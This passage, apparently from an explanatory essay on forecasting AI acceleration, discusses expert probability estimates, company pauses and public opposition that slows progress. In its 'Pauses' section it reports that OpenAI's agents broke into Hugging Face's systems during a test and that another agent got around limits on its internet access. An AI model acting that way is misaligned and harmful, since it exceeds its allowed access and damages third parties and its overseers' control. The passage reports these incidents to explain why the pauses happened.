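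Forecasters disagreed about this acceleration before the 2026 evidence appeared. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) surveyed eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. The median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computation would triple its pace by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor without people by the end of 2028. Clark was forecasting a different event, because AI could replace human researchers without working three times as fast.

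### Pauses

Vinge assumed that competition would stop governments from halting progress, but in 2026 AI companies paused some of the work themselves. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until the end of that month. In September another agent got around limits on its internet access, and OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model planned for release in October.

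Trends in chips, algorithms and time horizons can't be used to predict when a decision to pause AI development will be made. A general pause of six months would delay a forecast milestone by about six months, however fast AI was improving before it. That delay matters much more to someone who expects the milestone in 2028 than to someone who expects it in 2050. A pause at one company delays the milestone less, because competitors can continue their work.

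Pauses are also more likely when progress is fast. OpenAI stopped training because its agents had become capable enough to do serious damage, so the improvements that would bring a milestone closer also led to the delay. A forecaster who extends the technical trend and then adds an average delay for politics would miss this connection.

Eth and Davidson suggest that public reactions could hold progress at a steady rate, much as governments tightened COVID-19 restrictions when cases rose and relaxed them when cases fell. If people slow AI research whenever it seems too fast and speed it up whenever it seems too slow, growth could stay roughly exponential even if r is well above 1. An exponential curve might then forecast the date well, though the reason would be political and wouldn't appear in the past data behind the curve.

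People outside the companies can also slow progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If AI research needs ever more computing power for experiments, such delays would weaken the feedback loop too.

Pauses also make progress harder to judge from public charts, which leave out unreleased models. A forecaster who fits a curve to those charts may mistake a safety decision for a sign that the technology is reaching its limits.
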